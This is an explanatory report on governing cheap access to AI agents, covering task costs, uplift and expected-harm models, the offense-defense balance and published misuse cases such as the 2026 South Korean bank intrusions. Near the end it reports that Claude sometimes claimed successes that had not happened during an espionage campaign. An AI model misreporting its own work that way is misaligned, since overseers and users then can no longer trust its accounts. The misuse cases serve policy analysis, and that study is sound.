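# Governing cheap, universal access to highly capable AI agents

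## What AI agents are, and how cheap and widespread they have become

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a web browser or command line, to pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. While a chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent can take an instruction such as "find out why this program crashes and fix it", work on a computer for an hour, and return the repaired program. Several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in the United States and DeepSeek in China, now sell agents or the models inside them to the general public for a few cents to a few tens of dollars per task.

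Most customers want help with software, research or office work. Some of the same abilities can do serious harm, since an agent that can find a flaw in a program to repair it can also find one for a thief to exploit. Governing access to agents means deciding who may use which abilities, under what checks, and how much inconvenience everyone else should bear to stop the few who would misuse them.

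### The model, the agent software and the loop

The model does the reasoning. It is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a company sets by training the model on huge amounts of text and other data. The model takes in text and produces more text, but it cannot open a file or visit a website by itself. The agent software, which developers also call a harness or scaffold, lets it do these things.

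The software gives the model the user's goal and a list of the available tools. The model writes a request, for instance to run a program's tests. The software runs them and passes back the result, which might be an error message pointing to a particular line. The model then requests a change to that line, the software makes the change, and the tests run again. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times, until the model writes that the task is finished or the session reaches a limit on time or money. Because the model receives each result before its next step, it can correct many of its own mistakes, which it cannot do when it writes one long answer and stops.

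Each round also sends the model a record of the earlier rounds, so an agent reads far more than it writes. This affects cost because companies charge by the token, a fragment of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. In one suite of tests, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 read 28.3 billion tokens and wrote 275 million, or about one for every hundred it read, according to *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a profile by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. Much of what an agent reads is repeated, and companies charge much less for "cached" input, which is text the model has already processed.

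The model and the agent software are separate products, and one program can run many companies' models. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and others through the same 132 coding tasks, all in its own agent program, Stirrup. The large companies also make their own programs, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Meta's Muse Code. OpenAI offers its newest models in its own products and through an API, which lets outside programs send requests to a model (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). In September 2026 it also released the source code of the framework behind Codex and two other agent products, according to the Chinese technology writer 赛博禅心 (2026) in *OpenAI年度发布会实录*.

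Agent software is therefore a poor place to control access, since someone blocked from one program can download another. Strong models are scarcer, and a company that runs one on its own servers can see some of what the agent is doing, because the software sends tool results back to the model.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how large a job an agent can finish by the time a human expert would need for it. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task at which it succeeds about half the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the time horizon on software tasks at about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. The second estimate was rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test suite had few very long tasks and the model had nearly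 exhausted it. Anthropic has released several stronger models since March, and measurement has not caught up. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". A day of skilled software work is still a reasonable unit for pricing an agent in late 2026.

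### Price per task

"Cheap, universal access" covers four separately measurable things: the price of a task, the skill a user needs, who may sign up, and whether a person can run the agent without a provider. A product can be accessible in one of these ways and restricted in another.

Token prices are a weak guide to the price of a task, because models differ in how many tokens they use to do the same work. Artificial Analysis runs each model through nine sets of tests in coding, science, office work and general knowledge, adds up the charges, divides by the number of tasks and takes a weighted average. It also combines the test results into a score called the Intelligence Index. The table gives its figures from October and November 2026, with each model at its highest effort setting. The figures for the two cheapest models come from *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* by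 Artificial Analysis (2026), and the token prices for OpenAI's models come from *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* by the programmer Willison (2026).

| Model | Maker | Index score | Cost per task | Price per million tokens (input / output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 65 | $26.54 | $8 / $40 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 57 | $6.24 | $10 / $50 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 55 | $1.27 | $2 / $10 |
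| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | 36 | $0.41 | $0.10 / $0.50 |
| Muse Ember | Meta | 36 | $0.14 | $0.10 / $0.50 |

The most expensive model costs about 190 times as much per task as the cheapest. Most of that difference arises among the highest-scoring models. Fable 5.2 scores ten points more than GPT-6.1 Sol but costs about 21 times as much. Users can make a similar trade-off within one model by changing how long it reasons. Artificial Analysis found that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at low effort, for $0.98 a task, and 58 at maximum effort, for $10.04 a task.

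Cheap models perform much better on some types of work than others. Muse Ember matched GPT-6 Astra on one test of office automation. But Claude Haiku 5.5, which has the same overall score as Muse Ember, passed 20% of a set of scientific research tasks, while GPT-6 Astra passed 63%. A model's low average score or low price is therefore weak evidence of whether it can help with a particular harmful task.

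A worked example shows what a day's software job might cost. Suppose that the agent reads 20 million tokens, 95% of them at the cached rate, and writes 200,000. The ratio of reading to writing is close to the one for Fable 5.2 above; the total and the cached share are assumptions. Willison lists OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million tokens of fresh input, $0.40 for cached input and $40 for output, so the bill is:

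(1 × $8) + (19 × $0.40) + (0.2 × $40) = $23.60

The same number of tokens on Muse Ember, at $0.10, $0.004 and $0.50, would cost about 28 cents, but the weaker model would be more likely to fail, and failures raise the effective price. If an agent succeeds half the time and each attempt is independent, a user needs two attempts on average, which doubles the first figure to $47.20. In practice, attempts at the same task are rarely fully independent, and a job beyond the model's ability may fail no matter how many times the user pays for it.

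Actual bills are similar in size. In its cost guide for Claude Code, Anthropic puts average spending across its business customers at about $13 per developer per active day, and below $30 for 90% of users. These developers work alongside an agent and may give it many small jobs, so the figure is only a check on the order of magnitude. It is still far below a day's pay for a software engineer in a rich country. An earlier version of the guide, Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively*, put the average at $6 a day in mid-2025. Spending per developer has about doubled since then, even though new models often cost less per token than the ones they replace. The most likely explanation is that developers now give agents more work.

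### Skill, sign-up and private use

Coding agents began as tools for programmers, who typed instructions at a command line. Newer products are much easier to use. OpenAI's "dots", introduced in September 2026, are always-on assistants, each with its own cloud computer and browser. Users can phone a dot and tell it what to do. In an example from 爱范儿's *OpenAI 年度发布会最全总结* (2026), a competitor launches a rival product after office hours, an employee calls the dot, and by morning it has reworked the launch plan and publicity material. Speech is already a common way to use AI. Google's *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026) reports that 63% of users talk to its Gemini assistant.

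Giving an agent instructions now takes little skill, but judging its work can take a lot. Someone with no training can see whether a website loads but may not be able to tell whether a chemical procedure is sound, and an agent that cannot test the procedure may not be able to tell either. Unlike price, the skill needed to use an agent has no standard measure. The best measure would be the share of untrained people who complete a given task with an agent's help.

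Almost anyone can sign up for the largest AI services. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. The Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in August 2026, up from 650 million the previous October, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google’s Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). The two totals cover different periods and many people use both services, so they cannot be added together.

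These figures also overstate the use of agents, since most of the people counted may only chat. Earlier in 2026 OpenAI reported more than 2 million weekly users for Codex and more than 900 million for ChatGPT, or roughly one Codex user for every 450 ChatGPT users. Codex was growing quickly, and OpenAI has launched more agent products since, so the proportion of agent users is probably higher now. For governance, the number of people who could start using an agent tomorrow matters as much as the number who use one today. A ChatGPT user who wants a dot, for instance, needs only a more expensive subscription. OpenAI opened dots first to its Pro and Business Premium customers, according to 赛博禅心.

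A developer can offer one model under two sets of access rules. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on the same model and sold at the same price. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic offers it to all users. Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, notes that Mythos comes without those safeguards. Organisations must apply for Mythos through verification programmes for security work and the life sciences. The number of Fable users is therefore a poor measure of how many people can use all of the model's capabilities.

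People can also run agents privately, using open-weight models. Anyone can download such a model's parameters and run it on their own or rented machines without its maker's involvement. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months. In the October tests, the highest-scoring models with released weights were DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z AI. Both scored 32, while the leader scored 58. Another Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46, but its maker had not yet released the weights. DeepSeek's model was closer to the leader in coding than in science. It scored 28% on real-world coding tasks, against the leader's 46%, and 13% on scientific research tasks, against 63%.

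Private use is not always the cheapest option. Artificial Analysis put DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at $0.60 per task, about four times the cost of Muse Ember, which Meta offers only through its own services. "Private" here also means more than confidential. When someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, there is no provider to run safety checks. A provider that promises to store nothing can still check what passes through its servers, as OpenAI does with a service it calls Private Intelligence.

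No single product was the most open on all four counts in late 2026. Anyone could buy access to the strongest public model, but it was expensive and had safeguards. The cheapest model was available only through its maker, and the models that people could run privately were weaker than the leading ones.

### Misuse, uplift and dual-use

Misuse is harm that a person intentionally causes with an AI system. For example, a man misuses an agent if he directs it to break into a company's payroll system and divert the wages. If an employee asks an agent to fetch a file and the agent breaks into another firm's server to get it, this is not misuse, because the employee did not intend the break-in, though the harm may be just as great. The difference affects which remedy to choose, since checking the employee's identity would not have prevented the break-in.

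Uplift is how much an AI system raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the tools they would have had anyway. As a formula:

uplift = P(success with the AI system) − P(success with the other tools available)

Suppose that 2 in 100 novices could build working malicious software with a search engine and online tutorials, and that 20 in 100 could do so with an agent. The agent's uplift is then 18 percentage points. An agent that recites a dangerous-sounding textbook passage provides almost no uplift if the reader could have found the passage in ten minutes. Once a capable open-weight model is available, it becomes one of the "other tools" in the comparison, so a new closed model of the same strength provides less uplift, even though the total danger has not fallen.

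Dual-use knowledge or abilities can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. Penetration testing, in which a specialist attacks a network at its owner's request to find the weak points, is a standard example because a criminal would take many of the same steps. Writing a blackmail letter to a named person draws on an ordinary skill, but the request is not dual-use. It has no legitimate version, so a provider can refuse it without turning away honest customers. Dual-use requests are harder to handle because a network's owner and a criminal may send identical text.

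Providers and governments have three main controls for such cases. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a provider to establish who a customer is, and sometimes why they want a service, before providing it. Capability gating means giving different users access to different capabilities, as Anthropic does with Fable and Mythos. Monitoring means examining what users do with a system, during or after use, to detect, stop or report misuse.

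## The argument that wider access raises misuse risk, premise by premise

The usual case for restricting access to AI agents has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Some people want to cause serious harm.
2. Many of them fail or never try, because they lack skill, time or money.
3. Agents supply these things cheaply.
4. Defenders do not gain as much from agents as attackers do.
5. Expected harm therefore rises as more people get access.

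Critics dispute every premise, and the evidence varies with the kind of harm. Many people want to steal money online, for instance, but very few want to start an epidemic.

### Expected harm as a product

The argument is easier to test when its parts are quantities. Expected harm over a year is:

expected harm = people with access × share with intent × share who try × chance of success × damage per success

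"Expected" means averaged over many possible years, so a small chance of a huge disaster can count as much as a steady run of lesser crimes. Know-your-customer rules, capability gating and monitoring affect different factors in the multiplication.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the argument. Suppose 1 billion people can use an agent, roughly the number who use each of the largest AI services. One in a million of them, or 1,000 people, wants to cause serious harm, and 10% of those try in a given year, which makes 100 attempts. If agents raise the chance of success from 1% to 10%, successes rise from 1 to 10 a year. If the low cost of agents also leads twice as many people to try, successes rise to 20 a year.

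In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), Righetti, a researcher at the nonprofit GovAI, applied the same kind of formula to one narrow case, using real estimates. The case is an individual or a group of up to five people making a virus and causing an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. In one scenario, AI enables a further 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. The annual chance of such an epidemic then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths rise from about 2,000 a year to 14,000. Six biosecurity experts and five forecasters with strong records also estimated the annual chance, and their medians rose from 0.1% to 0.6%.

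The uncertainty is much larger than the gap between Righetti's and the reviewers' estimates. Righetti's 90% range for the AI scenario runs from 0.15% to about 13% a year. The bottom of that range equals the central estimate without AI, but this does not mean that AI might add nothing. Someone who thinks very few people would try, for example, will have a low estimate with or without AI.

### How rare is intent?

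The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that for any destructive act, "there is some residual fraction of humans who would choose to take that action". That fraction depends on the act. Righetti estimated how many people, out of every million who could make a virus for an attack, would try to do so in a given year. The estimates were about 0.3 for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 0.03 for science and engineering graduates, and 0.01 for everyone else. The illustrative example assumes 0.1 per million, which is within this range. All these figures rest on judgement. Righetti drew on past attempts to obtain biological weapons, but also on looser comparisons such as attempts to assassinate US presidents.

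The record of attacks supports the view that intent is very rare. *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* reports that only one bioterrorist attack since the 1980s has killed anyone, the anthrax letters of 2001. The biosecurity practitioners Olvera interviewed attribute this partly to the difficulty of such attacks and partly to a lack of motive. An attacker cannot aim a virus or control when it spreads, and it may reach the attacker's own side. People who want to hurt others usually do better with a bomb, a gun or a cyberattack. AI agents make those attacks easier too, so on this view they do little to draw anyone towards biological weapons.

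This objection is strong against the claim that agents will bring a wave of biological attacks but weak against the general argument, because if agents make bombings and cyberattacks easier, misuse can rise while biological attacks stay rare. The record may also undercount intent, since the authorities do not publicise every failed plot. Public sources list about eight US incidents involving the poison ricin this century, roughly one every three years, but some specialists told Righetti that the true rate of intent was above ten a year.

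Past behaviour is also a weak predictor of what people will do once a method becomes easier. Sandbrink (2023) pointed out in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* that if AI assistants make difficult laboratory work seem achievable, more people may attempt it, making it more likely that one succeeds. Righetti's AI scenario accounts for this by doubling the rate of attempts among people without a biology doctorate.

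Rarity therefore makes the risk smaller without removing it. One person in 10 million is still 100 people among a billion users.

### What holds people back

If difficulty stops most would-be attackers, the added risk from making attacks easier depends largely on who can then succeed. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, modelled this for biological attacks. They treated an attack as a chain of independent steps, all of which must succeed. They assumed that actors' power follows a power law, with very many weak actors and a handful of strong ones. The chance of completing a step follows an S-shaped curve. It is low for weak actors, climbs steeply in the middle and levels off near certainty for the strongest.

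A much simpler version, again with invented numbers, illustrates their result. Suppose 10,000 weak actors each have a 10% chance of success at every step, and 10 strong actors each have a 90% chance. If everyone tries once, the expected numbers of successes are as follows.

| Steps in the chain | Successes by weak actors | Successes by strong actors |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 5.9 |
| 4 | 1 | 6.6 |
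| 3 | 10 | 7.3 |
| 2 | 100 | 8.1 |

With five steps, strong actors account for almost every success, but with three, weak actors have more successes than strong ones, solely because there are more weak actors. In Sandberg and Nelson's full model, too, a powerful actor is the likely culprit in a biological attack, but weaker actors can quickly become the more likely culprits as the number of steps falls. An agent that completes some of the steps reduces the number its user must complete.

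The model also supports an objection, because when the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one largely determines who succeeds. If a weak actor has a 1-in-1,000 chance at the hardest step, even perfect help with all the others cannot raise the overall chance above 1 in 1,000.

In *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, Montague (2023) argues that biology has such a step. How far a new organism spreads depends mostly on the environment it enters, so nobody can calculate it from the organism's genes, no matter how good their AI is. They would have to test it, which Montague considers at least tens of thousands of times harder than the earlier steps and out of reach for anyone without great resources. On this argument, governments should use intelligence work to look for the few large programmes capable of such testing, and worry less about restricting the tools that many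 individuals use.

Many of the experts Righetti interviewed disagreed that any single technical step would stop every attempt. Part of this disagreement comes from considering different weapons. Montague's argument concerns new organisms that could cause a global catastrophe, while Righetti's main estimates concern known viruses and count any epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. A weak group might be unable to create such an organism but still have some chance of causing an epidemic of that size with a known virus.

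Experts also disagree widely about how many people already have the means. Olvera asked two of them how many Americans could misuse viral genomes. Matt Sharkey, of the research organisation RAND, estimated 6,000 to 10,000 people in universities, and more with companies included. Montague estimated 40 to 70. If the lower figure is right, the risk today is smaller, but difficulty is also stopping more people, so more would change if AI removed that difficulty.

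Software attacks have fewer obstacles of this kind, because an agent can test each step itself. In biology, an agent still needs a person or a laboratory robot to run the tests.

### What agents add to existing tools

Agents raise the risk only by the uplift they provide. In 2024 Sayash Kapoor and colleagues called the added danger "marginal risk" in their work on open-weight models, and argued that existing research was not good enough to measure it. In the illustrative example, agents add nine successes a year:

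extra successes = attempts × uplift = 100 × (10% − 1%) = 9

Suppose instead that people could already reach 8% with an open-weight model. A new agent that raised this to 10% would add only two successes per hundred, and withholding it would not prevent the other eight. This is a serious objection to restricting any one product, since the restriction inconveniences every honest customer whether or not it prevents much harm.

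The objection has had most support in the case of biological information. Batalis, in *AI and Biorisk*, found that beginners could learn much of the basic science from school courses, training programmes and free videos. In autumn 2023 it was unclear whether chatbots offered any advantage over a web search. Batalis also stressed that producing a biological agent takes practical laboratory skill as well as information. Hyperdimensional's *AI Biorisk* goes further and argues that AI is the wrong stage of production to regulate. It adds that advocates of regulation often fail to explain how AI would make new weapons simple enough for untrained people to produce.

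That evidence is dated. Batalis assessed chatbots that answered questions and explicitly left out more capable future tools. *How to Solve AI Biosecurity* reports that in December 2024, researchers from several universities and companies reviewed the literature and still concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate biological risk. By April 2025, OpenAI had reversed its earlier assessment. In a warning from that year, which Righetti quotes, the company said its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats.

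The need for practical skill is a better objection, but it applies to some kinds of skill more than others. Sandbrink divided tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and find hard to write down, into several types. AI assistants may do little for muscle memory, such as handling a pipette. They could help more with the small adjustments that experienced scientists make but rarely record, because these can be put into words. They could also help one person combine knowledge from fields that would normally require a team.

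A marginal comparison can mislead when new models arrive every few weeks. Suppose that attempted misuse has a 1% chance of success, and nine models in a row each raise that chance by one percentage point. Every developer could truthfully call its own contribution small, yet the chance would have risen to 10%. Marginal risk is the right measure for deciding whether to withhold one model, but hospitals, banks and public health agencies need enough protection for the total risk they face.

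Agents also replace labour, not just skill. Attackers could always try to hire specialists or spend years learning, so agents matter most to people with neither the money nor the patience, who can now buy roughly a day of software work for about $24. The premise that agents supply cheap skill and labour is therefore hard to dispute for attacks on software. For biology, whether it holds depends on how much laboratory work still requires a trained person.

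### Lower barriers and higher ceilings

The formula's last term, damage per success, can also change. In 2023, Sandbrink distinguished between AI lowering the barrier to misuse, which lets more people cause harm that was already possible, and raising the ceiling, which makes worse harm possible. Sandbrink expected language models mainly to lower the barrier. Biological design tools, models trained on biological data to design proteins and other agents, were expected mainly to raise the ceiling, because only skilled scientists could use them well.

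A lower barrier increases the number of people who try and their chance of success, and a higher ceiling increases the damage when they succeed. These effects multiply. In the illustrative example, a lower barrier raises successes from 1 to 10, so if the typical success also became three times as damaging, expected harm would be 30 times its original level. Sandbrink warned of this combination, in which language models let people use design tools they could not have operated alone.

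Broad, cheap access mainly lowers the barrier to misuse. The ceiling on harm can rise even if only a few laboratories have the most advanced tools, because a single capable group could use them to do more damage. Limiting public access to agents is therefore a weak response to a danger that comes from a small number of experts.

Bostrom's best-known thought experiment imagines that physics had turned out differently, and anyone could make a nuclear weapon at home from glass, metal and a battery. Some people would have used one, and no ordinary police force could have stopped them all. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* draws from such cases the hypothesis that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless society leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states have a limited ability to prevent crime,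 global governance is weak, and people's motives are diverse enough to include destructive ones. Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade.

If a single success would be a catastrophe, the average number of successes matters less than the chance of at least one. For *n* independent attempts, each with a chance *p* of success, that chance is:

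1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If there are 100 attempts a year and each independently has a probability *p* of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in a year is 63% when *p* is 1% and more than 99.99% when *p* is 10%. So even defences that stop 99 attempts in every 100 would probably let at least one through within a year or two.

The hypothesis is conditional. Bostrom did not show that any such weapon is coming, and a thought experiment is no basis for estimating how likely one is. The remedy would also be dangerous, since Bostrom thought stabilising a vulnerable world would take far stronger preventive policing and global governance. The narrower, practical lesson is that a good record with tools that can do limited damage is little evidence that society could cope with equally open access to much more destructive ones.

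### Do attackers gain more than defenders?

So far the calculation has treated defence as fixed, but defenders can use agents too. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when both sides invest more. In their model of software attacks, a system contains *N* undiscovered flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them at random, and the defender independently finds and repairs *D*. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed, so as long as neither side has found everything, the expected number is:

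usable flaws = *A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

For a system with 10 flaws and two equally matched sides, this gives:

| Flaws found by each side | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 2.1 |
| 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0 |

When attackers and defenders both search harder for flaws, the attacker benefits at first and the defender later. While each side finds only a few flaws, most of those the attacker finds are ones the defender has missed. Once the defender has found nearly all of them, the attacker has few left to use, however hard it searches.

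*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) defines a ratio, *R*, that can be used to locate the turning point. *R* is the effect of a little more AI on the attacker's side divided by the effect of a little more on the defender's. When *R* is above 1, extra AI is more effective for the attacker. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula, *R* is (*N* − *D*) / *A*. For a system with 10 flaws, it equals 9 when each side has found one, 1 when each has found five, and one-ninth when each has found nine. *The Adversarial Discount* also accounts for attackers' AI making the defender's AI less effective, which the older model leaves out. This loss grows as the defender relies more on its AI.

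Garfinkel and Dafoe's long-run result is encouraging, but it holds only if defenders find flaws faster than programmers create new ones, and repair what they find. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) adds that companies must invest in defence. Suppose that attackers find five of the ten flaws in a hospital's systems. If the hospital has also found and repaired five, attackers can use 2.5 of theirs on average, compared with all five if it has done nothing. Agents may therefore make a well-defended technology company safer while making a hospital that neglects defence less safe.

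The best reason to doubt that restrictions reduce harm is that broad access can also help defenders. The defender in the model is everyone with an interest in repairing the software, including small businesses, volunteer programmers and independent researchers. Restrictions may hold these people back more than criminals, who can turn to open-weight models. If each side finds 8 of 10 flaws under open access, the attacker has 1.6 usable flaws on average. A restriction that cuts the attacker's finds to 5 leaves 4 usable flaws if the defenders' finds fall to 2, but only 1 if they stay at 8. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a restriction on dual-use software skills can backfire unless most defenders keep their access.

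*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that asking which side the balance favours is probably not very useful, since the aim either way is to push it further towards defence. That makes sense for software, where attackers and defenders search for the same flaws and one repair can protect every copy of a program.

Other forms of attack lack these features. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that adding missiles on both sides probably continues to favour the attacker, because a defender cannot fill the sky with interceptors. They left attacks with pathogens to future work. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes the same difficulty in biology, where even a very capable model for predicting proteins may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone developed with a weaker model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*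 (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity, and that AI may increase that advantage. Even if an agent helps design vaccines and treatments quickly, they still need to be tested, manufactured and distributed.

Broad access helps defenders least in biology, which is also where agents have the most trouble making up for an attacker's missing skill. An access policy that suits software may be wrong for biology, even when the same agent can do both kinds of work.

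## What agents have so far enabled unskilled people to do

The evidence so far on whether agents can substitute for skill supports different conclusions in cybersecurity and biology. In cybersecurity, investigators have recovered records of real attacks, and a government institute has tested models on practice networks. In biology, researchers have relied on trials in which beginners attempt the same work with and without AI.

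### The South Korean bank attacks

South Korean banks began to find data leaks on 30 September 2026. Within about a week, at least five lenders had reported break-ins (Lee, 2026, *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*). Shinhan Bank lost the names, phone numbers, annual incomes and loan limits of about 25,000 customers, while Hana Bank said 89 of its customers were affected. Yegaram Savings Bank reported a breach affecting 40,000 people (Coker, 2026, *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*).

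By 14 October, regulators had counted 16 affected firms and about 100,000 exposed records (Park, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*, 2026). By 5 November, their count had risen to 40 incidents at 37 firms, with more than 470,000 records exposed and about 1 billion won ($745,000) stolen (The Korea Times, *Over 470,000 pieces of personal data leaked from 37 financial firms*, 2026). The money came from some smaller brokerages, insurers and online finance businesses, but their customers' funds remained intact.

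The Financial Services Commission, the country's financial regulator, has given conflicting accounts of what leaked. In October it listed names and resident registration numbers among the exposed data, but in November it said the leaks included no names, national identification numbers or bank account numbers. The November statement is also hard to reconcile with the victims' own disclosures. Daishin Securities, for example, said attackers had taken names, home addresses and encrypted account numbers in a breach affecting 38,490 people, according to Jun (2026), in *[COVER STORY] Bithumb, Mirae Asset, Daishin join growing list of cyberattack victims*. KB Kookmin Bank first reported 119 affected people, then 2,210 after a closer review, so early figures for the other firms may also be too low.

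CrowdStrike, an American security company, investigated the first wave. It linked the attacks it studied to one internet address, which led it to servers where the attacker had left records of AI sessions exposed. It concluded with "moderate confidence" that the attacker was a Chinese speaker seeking money, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026). The main tool was Chinese, the attacker wrote prompts in Chinese, and one session included questions about where criminals sell stolen Korean data.

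The attacker's identity is much less certain. In one session the attacker asked for a CV for a 26-year-old security researcher living in Guangdong, in southern China. 서 (2026) reported in *금융권 해킹 범인, 중국 거주 26세 추정…AI에 입력한 개인정보가 단서* that CrowdStrike thought these details were probably the attacker's own, but said it could not establish who the person was. Lee adds that the attacker had first entered a birth date that would make the person 19. Police were still considering both an individual and an organised group.

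### Which software and which models

Many headlines linked the attacks to Claude, but Claude Code can also run other companies' models. The attacker's main tool, ARTEX, also contains no model of its own. It is a free program for automated penetration testing, which a Chinese security engineer published in 2026. Lee and Coker both describe this arrangement:

| Agent software | Made by | Models the attacker ran in it |
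|---|---|---|
| ARTEX | A Chinese security engineer | Mainly DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
| Claude Code | Anthropic | GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 |

It is unclear whether the attacker also used one of Anthropic's own models. *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal, includes Claude among the models. Several accounts also describe the attacker "asking Claude" for things, but a question typed into Claude Code goes to whichever model the user has connected. Anthropic can examine requests that reach its own models, but it has far less opportunity to examine those that its software sends to another company's models.

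The attacker broke into banks using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, two open-weight models well behind the best. The leading American companies could not have prevented this by restricting their own models.

ARTEX was not hard to obtain either. 김 and 최 (2026) reported in *금융권 해킹 연루 AI 도구, 수백 대 서버서 포착…해커 신원 추적(종합)* that observers could see hundreds of servers around the world running it in early October. Its developer soon stopped publishing the code, but existing copies still work, according to 한 (2026) in *한국 금융권 해킹에 악용된 '아르텍스'···개발자, 공개·업데이트 중단*.

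### How much of the skill came from AI

Adam Meyers, who leads the CrowdStrike team that investigated the attacks, considers the attacker relatively unskilled. Asked in Moon's *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door* (2026) what AI had enabled this person to do, Meyers replied, "All of it." He gave equal weight to the victims' poor security and neglected systems. The attacker got in through outlying systems, such as one bank's loan enquiry service for brokers and another's mobile work system for employees.

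The regulators' inspections support the second half of that judgement. They found deficiencies at 130 of 555 financial firms, including missing security updates and a lack of round-the-clock monitoring. A lawmaker also told a parliamentary hearing that KB Kookmin had noticed the attacker on 27 September but treated the visit as the usual odd traffic. The bank blocked one address, and the attacker returned two days later from another, according to 오 (2026), in *[해킹 도미노] ② 10월 해킹 대란이 남긴 질문…왜 잇따라 뚫렸나*.

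The first half is harder to establish because uplift depends on how likely the attacker was to succeed without AI, which nobody knows. Criminals had automated tools for finding neglected systems long before AI agents, and might have broken into some of these banks with them. The evidence about the attacker's ability is also mixed. Leaving session records in the open is a beginner's mistake, but the CV listed achievements in penetration testing, which were either invented or a sign of some experience. CrowdStrike also sells protection against such attacks, so it has a commercial interest in making them seem serious. However, its researchers could read the attacker's requests and see what the tools had done, which is better evidence than most investigations of AI misuse have had.

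The evidence is stronger for the campaign's speed than for how much AI increased the attacker's abilities. CrowdStrike concluded that one financially motivated person could carry out several intrusions in a short time, but it did not attribute the attacks on all 37 firms to that person. Its report appeared on 7 October and covered attacks from late September to early October, while Daishin, for instance, first noticed suspicious access on 17 October. 오 concluded that the October incidents cannot all be attributed to the same attacker or to AI tools. Regulators also detected more than 4.4 million scans of financial systems on 21 October, mostly from North Korean addresses, but officials warned that an address does not show who is using it. The few break-ins CrowdStrike investigated are therefore a better measure of what one unskilled person can do with an agent than the whole wave of attacks.

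### Other published misuse cases

AI companies had described similar cases earlier. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report: August 2025* covered several groups that misused Claude, and in November 2025 the company described an espionage campaign that used Claude Code. In February 2026 Amazon's security team reported a case involving commercial AI services. The attackers' own skill varied widely in these cases.

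| Case | Attacker's own skill | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Data theft and extortion (August 2025) | High | At least 17 organisations hit, with some ransom demands above $500,000 |
| Ransomware for sale (August 2025) | Low | Working malicious software, sold to other criminals for $400 to $1,200 |
| North Korean remote workers (August 2025) | Low | Jobs at technology companies, obtained by fraud |
| Espionage (November 2025) | High | About 30 targets, with a few successful break-ins |
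| Firewall break-ins (February 2026) | Limited | More than 600 devices in over 55 countries |

The ransomware seller and the remote workers are the clearest examples of AI replacing skill. Anthropic judged that the seller could not have built the core parts of the software without Claude. Some of the remote workers could not write basic code or communicate professionally in English, yet they passed technical interviews and kept their jobs. As with the Korean attacker, though, investigators were judging what these people could have done unaided.

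The espionage group relied less on AI for skill. Anthropic had "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group, according to Campus Technology's *Cyber Espionage Campaign Exploits Claude Code Tool to Infiltrate Global Targets* (2025). The targets included technology companies, financial firms, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions. The group mostly gained labour. It still needed its own expertise, because Claude sometimes reported successes that had not happened, and a beginner might have believed them. North Korean hacking groups have used AI similarly. 오 cites a Microsoft assessment that three of eight such groups routinely used AI in their operations, and that one had produced more than 100 tailored decoy documents for South Korean targets.

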